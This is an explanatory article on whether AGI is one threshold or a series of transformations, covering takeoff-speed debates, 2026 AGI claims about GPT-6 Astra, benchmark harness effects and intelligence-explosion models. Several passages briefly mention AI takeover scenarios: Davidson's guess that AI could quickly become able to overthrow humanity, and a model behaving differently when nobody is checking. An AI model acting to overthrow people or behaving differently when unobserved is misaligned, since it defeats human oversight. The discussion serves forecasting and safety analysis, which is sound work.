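# Is AGI a single threshold or a series of technological transformations?

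## What are the two pictures of how AI could transform the world?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, from reading a medical scan to writing a program. Many researchers, economists and company heads expect it to change the world about as much as steam power did, and some expect far more. They disagree about how the change will happen. On the single-threshold view, one level of AI capability matters far more than any before or after it. On the staged view, AI brings several distinct transformations over time, none of them decisive. The staged view has a slow version, in which AI spreads over decades as electricity did, and a fast version, in which the stages follow one another within years and the gaps between them shrink.

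### Four terms

The threshold that people usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across almost all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and so do opinions on whether any system already qualifies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in circulation. They settle on systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the study's text, with human researchers directing and checking it.)

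Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across almost all cognitive tasks and, on some definitions, exceeds whole human organisations. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace that idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and note that forecasters often quantify it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A general-purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples.

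AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, while transformative AI describes the effect on the world, whatever the system's design, so the terms don't form a single scale. Many narrow programs together could count as transformative AI, while an AGI confined to a laboratory would not. A technology can also be general-purpose without being intelligent, as the electric motor was. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a new AI model and still disagree about whether it is an important development.

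### Three questions in one

People arguing over the two pictures tend to conflate three questions: whether AI capability jumps or climbs smoothly, whether its effects on society come abruptly or gradually, and whether there is one decisive change or several.

AI capability can climb smoothly and still have abrupt economic effects. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose AI can replace humans at any work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year, starting from about 1% of human output. If human output stays fixed, total output grows by about 2% in the first year, then 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%, even though the growth rate of AI output never changes. Anyone watching only the economy would see very little, and then an upheaval. This result depends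 heavily on the assumption of perfect replacement. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output and its growth slows.

Conversely, a jump in capability can have little immediate effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, and its predecessor was not. Yet Yudkowsky judged that neither version had much affected the outside world by then. His explanation was that designing a vaccine already took about a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

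The number of decisive changes is also a separate question. Slow progress could lead to a single change that matters far more than any other, and a series of sudden shocks could occur without any one of them dominating. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, five of which follow.

| Capability | Effects on society | Decisive changes | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
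| Smooth | Gradual | Several | Models improve a little each year and firms take decades to reorganise around them |
| Smooth | Abrupt | One | AI output triples yearly, unnoticed until it overtakes human output |
| Smooth | Abrupt | Several | Software work changes within a year or two, then laboratory science, then factories |
| Jump | Gradual | Several | A breakthrough in the laboratory waits on regulators, buyers and builders, sector by sector |
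| Jump | Abrupt | One | A machine redesigns itself and leaves everyone else behind |

All of these are logically possible, though not equally likely. A big enough jump gives institutions less time to slow things down, so people who expect a jump mostly expect abrupt effects too. But some informed people hold the mixed positions. Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic skeptics, who may well expect AGI soon but don't expect the economy to change until the 2040s or later. They treat this as a separate dimension of disagreement, rather than placing the group at the far end of a single scale from optimist to doubter.

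### Capability, deployment, transformation

A forecast of "when AI arrives" can refer to several dates, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A capability exists once a system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, where outsiders may not know about it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or routines. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

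Electricity reached these stages at very different times. Thomas Edison's company opened a central power station in Manhattan in 1882. American factories adopted electric motors widely only after 1900, and the great rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. The RAND study estimates the lag between first adoption and productivity gains across the sector at two to four decades.

Nobody knows whether AI will repeat that lag. Software needs no new power lines to each customer, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough system might also help its owners install it. But signing up for a chatbot takes far less work than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, and the rebuilding is what took so long. Sarma and colleagues keep the three stages but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will match the historical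 ones.

The distinction resolves some disagreements. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. A similar distinction may explain an odd result in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116.

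It is hard to say how much of that 69-year gap is a forecast of slow deployment. The RAND study attributes the gap in one place to the need for economic deployment, and in another lists it as an effect of how the surveyors framed the question. These explanations call for different reactions, and the medians alone are not enough to distinguish them. The medians were also unstable. Since the previous year's survey, the first had moved 13 years closer and the second 48.

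### From Good's machine to Christiano's growth rates

The argument for a single threshold goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

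Good's reasoning includes a threshold, the point at which machines become better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't specify how quickly they would improve after that. The first ultraintelligent machine might need a week or thirty years to design its successor, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Most of the later debate is about these questions, which Good left open.

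The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known debate about these two pictures in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly take over most industries. Few investors would believe this business plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe it when the company is a small team of AI minds.

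Hanson also cited a real case, that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and in 1968 he demonstrated a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Then he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users, so no single group gets far ahead.

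Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, printed in the same book, explains this with an example. Suppose a team improves one of its tools by 50%. If that tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better, and the process has a much better chance of continuing. An AI that improves its own thinking is closer to the second case, because thinking accounts for most of its performance, whereas a better text editor leaves the writer's brain unchanged.

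Neither side had much evidence. Engelbart is a single case, and it concerns editing tools. Yudkowsky's percentages illustrate a mechanism but don't measure it. Still, the quantity he pointed to, the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, is real, and people can now try to observe it. Sarma and colleagues call it the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains and want laboratories to track it in a standard way.

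Hanson thought AI could change the pace of growth itself, on the same scale as the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry had, most likely through computer copies of human brains. But he denied that one project would control the change. In his scenario, the leading project is hardly more than a year ahead of its rivals. So when the two men debated live in 2011, the motion was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Who ends up in control is a fourth question, which people have confused with the other three ever since.

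By this time, people in the debate were using the word "takeoff" for AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. It remained vague what had to happen in that time. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

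The test is easier to understand as annual growth rates. Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which works out to just under 3% a year. Christiano's question is whether the world will spend some years growing at around 19% on its way from 3% to 100%, or skip that phase.

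"Slow" is misleading here, because world output has never grown at anything like 19% a year. The tripling economy described earlier also barely passes the test, because output multiplies by 1.98 in the four years before its one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output raises that above two. A world that goes from 2% growth to 100% in five years therefore counts as a slow takeoff. Christiano's slow takeoff belongs with the fast version of the staged view and has little in common with electricity, which took decades.

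Christiano expects this because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical, and it produced hardly any power. In his exchange with Christiano, he says his main expectation is that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". On that path, the 19% phase never comes and there is no warning in the output figures.

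The world may have skipped such a phase twice before. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that took *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found that output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and that it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution was not an exception of this kind. The prehistoric figures are sparse guesses, so they give little support to either side, but they suggest that a takeoff too fast for Christiano's test would not be entirely new.

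The test also covers only one of the three questions, the one about effects on society. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff by AI's capabilities, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Because this measure depends on what AI could automate, a takeoff might be over before employers had automated much. People who quote a takeoff speed do not always say whether they mean capabilities or effects on society.

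### Who holds which position today

Yudkowsky remains the clearest example of the single-threshold view, at least as he argued it in 2021, when he expected precursors of every kind and then one abrupt and final change. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to produce its own successors by writing code and doing research. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Kokotajlo has since co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to very rapid gains within a few years.

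Christiano has argued that change would be continuous but still fast enough to overturn the economy within years. Hanson, in his debate with Yudkowsky, expected the next in a series of growth revolutions, with the gains spread widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to come slowly, in stages, and call AI a "normal technology".

Some positions fall between the two pictures. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) expects most effects of AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies but allows a small chance of a true rupture. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that human-level intelligence would require a different design from today's language models. His claim is about capability and doesn't settle the other two questions. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of an expert panel, the median member expected AI to matter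 by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century".

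## Can anyone tell when AGI has been reached?

In September 2026, two executives with a stake in the answer said that AGI was here. One was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

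He was also vague about when it had happened. According to an account of the briefing quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and noted that it no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. He guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* pairs that remark with one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly made days earlier, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term".

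On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Brockman reshared the new post and said the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

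The AGI Society runs a research conference and a journal on the subject. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The society found that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI. It used evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

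The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, which Astra formalised and checked.

### One model, two scores

Astra's most quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher for doing so in fewer moves. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

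The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why the harness matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model writes out private reasoning before each move. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to figure out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

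Astra's two scores differ for the same reason. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, whereas the Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

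There is a decent case for either of Astra's scores, 99.9% or 62.7%. A chess player who forgot her whole analysis after every move would play badly, but few people would conclude that she couldn't reason, which supports using the higher score. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, a common interface that allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with nothing but its own notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

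The higher score also doesn't clearly separate Astra from everything before it. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, a rival model, from 30.2% to clearing every level. Nor does a model need 100% to match the average human tester, who OpenAI estimated would score 48% on the public games because most people waste moves. If that estimate is about right for the hidden games, Astra may have outscored the average tester even in the harness that made it forget.

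ARC Prize called the result a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of what people learn to do.

### Where people have drawn the line

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something most people care about, but "most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the definition with OpenAI's own figures. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires automating a workflow of several steps. These scores don't measure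 the share of economically valuable work Astra can do, but they don't look like those of a system that outperforms people at most work.

The company also defines AGI more loosely, as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). This definition doesn't mention work or autonomy, so a model could easily meet it and fail the charter's definition.

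Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework instead proposes a continuous scale of intelligence that rates how capable a system is separately from how general it is. To use examples from Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very capable. A scale like this replaces the question of whether a system is AGI with the questions of how capable and how general it is.

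To make AGI measurable, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

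The result is a profile of scores across ten faculties, and someone still has to choose the threshold for AGI. It could be beating the median adult on all ten or, much harder, reaching the 99th percentile on all of them. Nobody can apply either threshold yet, because there are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a simpler measure that scores ten domains, each worth 10%, and adds them into a single total. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds objects that an average can hide a disqualifying gap. A system that retains nothing between sessions loses only ten points, yet it can't build on experience, which Reynolds considers essential to general intelligence. He proposes weighting the domains by how central they are to human intelligence. But his illustrative weights give long-term storage only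 7%, so a system with no lasting memory and full marks elsewhere would rise from 90 to 93. Changing the weights doesn't make any domain a requirement. He also proposes retesting systems after a delay to see what they have retained, which addresses the problem more directly.

Some people think AGI has already been reached. A comment in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had made a similar claim in 2023, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI before companies did, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas today's models need most of the internet.

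### Do all definitions fail?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", think imprecise wording is not the only problem with defining AGI. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they sort definitions of AGI into three kinds, based on a system's impact on the world, its internals or its behaviour in tests, and argue that each kind fails.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as AI that outperforms people at most work. On one view, this definition describes the state of the world and can't be tested on a system alone in a laboratory, because whether AI outperforms people depends on laws, workplaces and what people allow it to do. On this view, AI can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, because society won't let it run large experiments on people.

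That example proves less than they need it to. A surgeon who loses her licence can't do her job either, but she still knows how to operate. Similarly, what an AI could do if people let it is a fact about the AI, and Davidson's measure of takeoff relies on that fact when it counts the tasks AI could readily automate. The practical half of their argument is much stronger. Finding out what a system could do in a hospital requires testing it in a hospital or a very realistic simulation of one, and the same goes for every other kind of workplace. By the time this testing is finished, much of the slow work of adoption is over.

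Some definitions of AGI depend on whether a system really understands, reasons or plans as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody knows how to observe this well, and that behavioural tests such as the Turing test keep failing as substitutes because engineers build systems that pass without working like a human mind. They set internals aside because they are interested in AI's effects. That is reasonable for an economist, but someone who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way when nobody is checking has good reason to care about its internals and to develop better ways of observing them.

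That leaves behaviour, which in practice means benchmarks. Critics complain that developers learn to beat the benchmark without making anything more useful. ARC-AGI-3 is a good check on this, since ARC Prize built it around unfamiliar games to make preparation hard. Before the launch, ARC Prize also expected people to keep one advantage over machines, because even an AI that solved a game might need many more moves than a person. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

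So the test's makers did learn something from it, but they still wouldn't call the model AGI. Benchmarks seem better for refuting claims that machines can't do a particular thing than for confirming that they can do everything. Failures also need careful interpretation, as Sol's low score in a harness that wiped its memory shows. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single benchmark is enough to define AGI. A broad set of hidden, independently checked tests might be enough, but Burnell's team hasn't yet had the chance to find out.

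Their boldest claim is that a company's declaration of AGI has no practical consequences. This got a small test in September. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the market didn't react to Huang's announcement. This is weak evidence, because investors may have distrusted Huang or share prices may already have reflected Astra's abilities. OpenAI did limit access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, but because the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a narrower standard defined without reference to AGI.

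### Why the tests trigger years apart

Human abilities tend to be correlated. People who reason well usually have good working memories too, so testing one ability gives some information about the others. AI abilities don't follow the same pattern. A system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that humans find easy, which is usually called jaggedness. A test that is a good indicator of a person's broader abilities may therefore reveal little about what an AI system can do beyond the test.

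People can agree on every measurement of AI progress and still disagree by years about when AGI arrived. Suppose there are ten abilities, and AI reaches human level in one more of them each year. Someone who looks only at the first ability would announce AGI in year one, someone who requires most of them would announce it in year six, and someone who requires all ten would announce it in year ten. If AI had reached human level in all ten abilities in the same year, all three would have announced AGI that year.

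Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. That standard would be met in year eight. Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses such critics of moving the goalposts.

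| Standard | What a system must do | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of tasks through language | Met by 2023, in their view |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Brockman says AGI is here, but Astra's office-work scores are middling |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not enough evidence |
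| Marcus and Brundage | Succeed at eight of ten varied tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count |
| Burnell and colleagues | Match people across ten faculties | Unknown, because some tests don't exist yet |

The same release can look like progress toward AGI on one measure and a step back on another. The Next Web reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared Astra with its predecessor, Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

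The argument started again in November, this time over superintelligence. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that checks each logical step. According to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, the Lean community confirmed within a day that the proof establishes the original statement without hidden assumptions, though no human yet knows why the theorem is true.

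Elon Musk took an AI's mathematical feat as proof that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* noted that he named no model that had reached that level. Yann LeCun answered that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Readers quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* replied that the teenager had 17 years of training first, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies have some force, but AI's abilities are still uneven across tasks.

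According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is harder than nearly anything else people do, so what holds AI back in other fields must be a lack of specialised knowledge, context and know-how rather than raw intelligence. This assumes that all tasks fall into a single order of difficulty, with mathematics at the top. That is roughly believable for people, but the jaggedness of AI's abilities is evidence against it for machines. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a program like Lean can reject a wrong step at once, and nothing comparable exists on a busy road or in a hospital ward. The proof therefore doesn't show that the missing know-how will come quickly, though Wang may still be right that it will.

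### Day, night and a long dusk

AGI can still mark an important difference even if nobody can say exactly when it arrives. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon and midnight are very different, and people plan their lives around the difference. Similarly, Reynolds points out that hybrids blur the edges of species, but species are still real groupings because shared ancestry and reproduction keep their traits together. He thinks general intelligence is a cluster of this sort.

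The comparison with nightfall is a good answer to anyone who argues that AGI can't matter because nobody can define it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on that argument. They expect the effects to arrive gradually and at different times in different sectors, however AGI is defined, and the comparison can't show that they're wrong.

The comparison with twilight also makes AGI seem easier to identify than it is. Daylight depends mostly on the height of the sun, so officials can pick an angle, call it the end of twilight and tell drivers when to switch on their headlights. The choice is arbitrary, but everyone can apply it. AI has many abilities that develop unevenly, with some advanced while others have yet to appear, so there is no comparable single quantity on which to set a threshold. The transition could last for years, during which people who agree completely about what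 clearly is and isn't AGI will go on disagreeing about whether it has been reached.

For one threshold to matter more than all the others, some ability would have to improve the rest. The usual candidate is the ability to do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to runaway progress, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They also note that a system might count as AGI while being nowhere near able to improve itself, or the reverse. None of the definitions in the table singles out the ability to do AI research.

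## Why might one threshold matter more than all the others?

Most improvements in AI don make the next improvement any easier. A better translation program, for example, mostly just helps people who need translations. A program that is better at AI research can help build an even better one, as Good argued, but he didn't work out how strong this effect would have to be to set off an intelligence explosion. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed that threshold as a number that people can try to measure.

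A second argument is that automating the last tasks that still need people could have sudden effects, even if AI never improves itself.

### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with a toy example. One AI system does research on a fixed stock of computer chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such systems. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so later doublings take more papers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

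Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two systems finish it in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes a little over a month. The intervals shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings fits into eight months.

In the general version, let *S* be the level of AI software and *I* all the research done on it so far, with *S* = *I*^*r*. The exponent *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, so a low *r* means that ideas are quickly getting harder to find. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, better software speeds up research proportionally, so d*I*/d*t* = *S*.

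To double *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. The workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes half that multiple, or 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
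|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | almost 14 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so even infinitely many of them would take only about 9.2 months in total. Software can't become infinitely good, and Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits. But they see no reason why those limits should lie just above the first systems that can do AI research.

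The first few doublings look similar in both cases. The first three take 2.7 months at *r* = 1.2 and 3.6 months at *r* = 0.8, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. The paths separate clearly only later, as doublings keep getting faster at *r* = 1.2 and slower at *r* = 0.8.

### Why continuous does not mean slow

In this model, software improves smoothly at every value of *r*, but the outcome when *r* is 1.2 is about as dramatic as anything Yudkowsky described.

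Tom Davidson had made this point two years earlier in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog by AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and journalist Kelsey Piper. He was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had taken some comfort in the steady progress between GPT models. Davidson agreed that progress had been steady and didn't expect a break in the trend, but he expected the world to move along it much faster once AI did the research.

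Davidson's reason was that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He put the training of GPT-4 at about 3 × 10^25 operations over four months, or 3 × 10^18 a second. GPT-4 takes about 10^12 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The chips that trained it could therefore produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. As models get larger, the computing power needed to train them grows faster than the power needed to run them, so he expected a model two generations later to handle tens of millions of tasks. If that model was as good as an average OpenAI researcher, the company would go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions, roughly 100,000 times as many. He guessed that AI would then need less than a year to go from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity easily.

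The least certain step is converting a number of AI copies into an equivalent number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson later acknowledged that the first AI able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. They expect any such disadvantage to shrink quickly, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

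A workforce 100,000 times larger also wouldn't make research 100,000 times faster. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that software efficiency would double every month or two instead of every six months. What happens after that depends on *r*.

### How much is known about *r*?

People can roughly estimate *r* from human research, before AI does all the research. They divide the rate at which software has become more efficient, meaning it needs less computing power for the same result, by the rate at which the research effort behind it has grown.

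Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured how much more efficient it became to train image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2022. It approximated research effort by counting the people who wrote papers that touched on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

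Estimates for other fields vary a lot. Epoch's central figures were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.6 for how much data a system needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. They divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

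Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of *r*, because the efficiency figures leave out improvements that developers make after training and don't fully capture new abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less computing power. Either might double *r*, so their best guess is 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing fast, which let them run more experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to 0.5 to 2 if hardware is held fixed. In that case, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if nobody steps in to prevent it.

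A range of 0.5 to 2 for *r* covers almost every outcome anyone has proposed. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at 0.5, and about 70% as long at 2. The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate across 1. Headcount is also a weak proxy for research effort. If the average researcher became less productive as the field grew, real effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the true *r* is higher. The evidence therefore makes an *r* above 1 quite believable, but 1.4 is not a measurement of what AI research will be like when AI does it.

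Software could still improve quickly if *r* were below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including the gains from new hardware. The improvement would start from AI that could already do all the work of AI researchers.

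### The last tasks that need people

The weak-link argument doesn't depend on feedback. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work. AI takes over a share *f* of those hours at no cost, and nothing can speed up the rest. The project now takes 100 × (1 − *f*) human hours, so the same staff can finish 1/(1 − *f*) times as many projects. Automating half the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

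Most of the gain comes at the end, even though AI's capability rises by the same modest step every year. If AI takes over another ten of the original hundred hours of work each year, output grows by 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth. In the tenth year AI does the last ten hours, and human labour no longer limits output. The surge comes as late as it did in the example of AI output tripling each year, but here AI replaces people at only one part of the work at a time.

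Several economists have modelled this, including Charles Jones, whose earlier work on how ideas drive growth also underlies much of the feedback model. In 2017, he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones worked out when AI automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode, and when essential tasks that are hard to improve would hold it back. He returned to the subject in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

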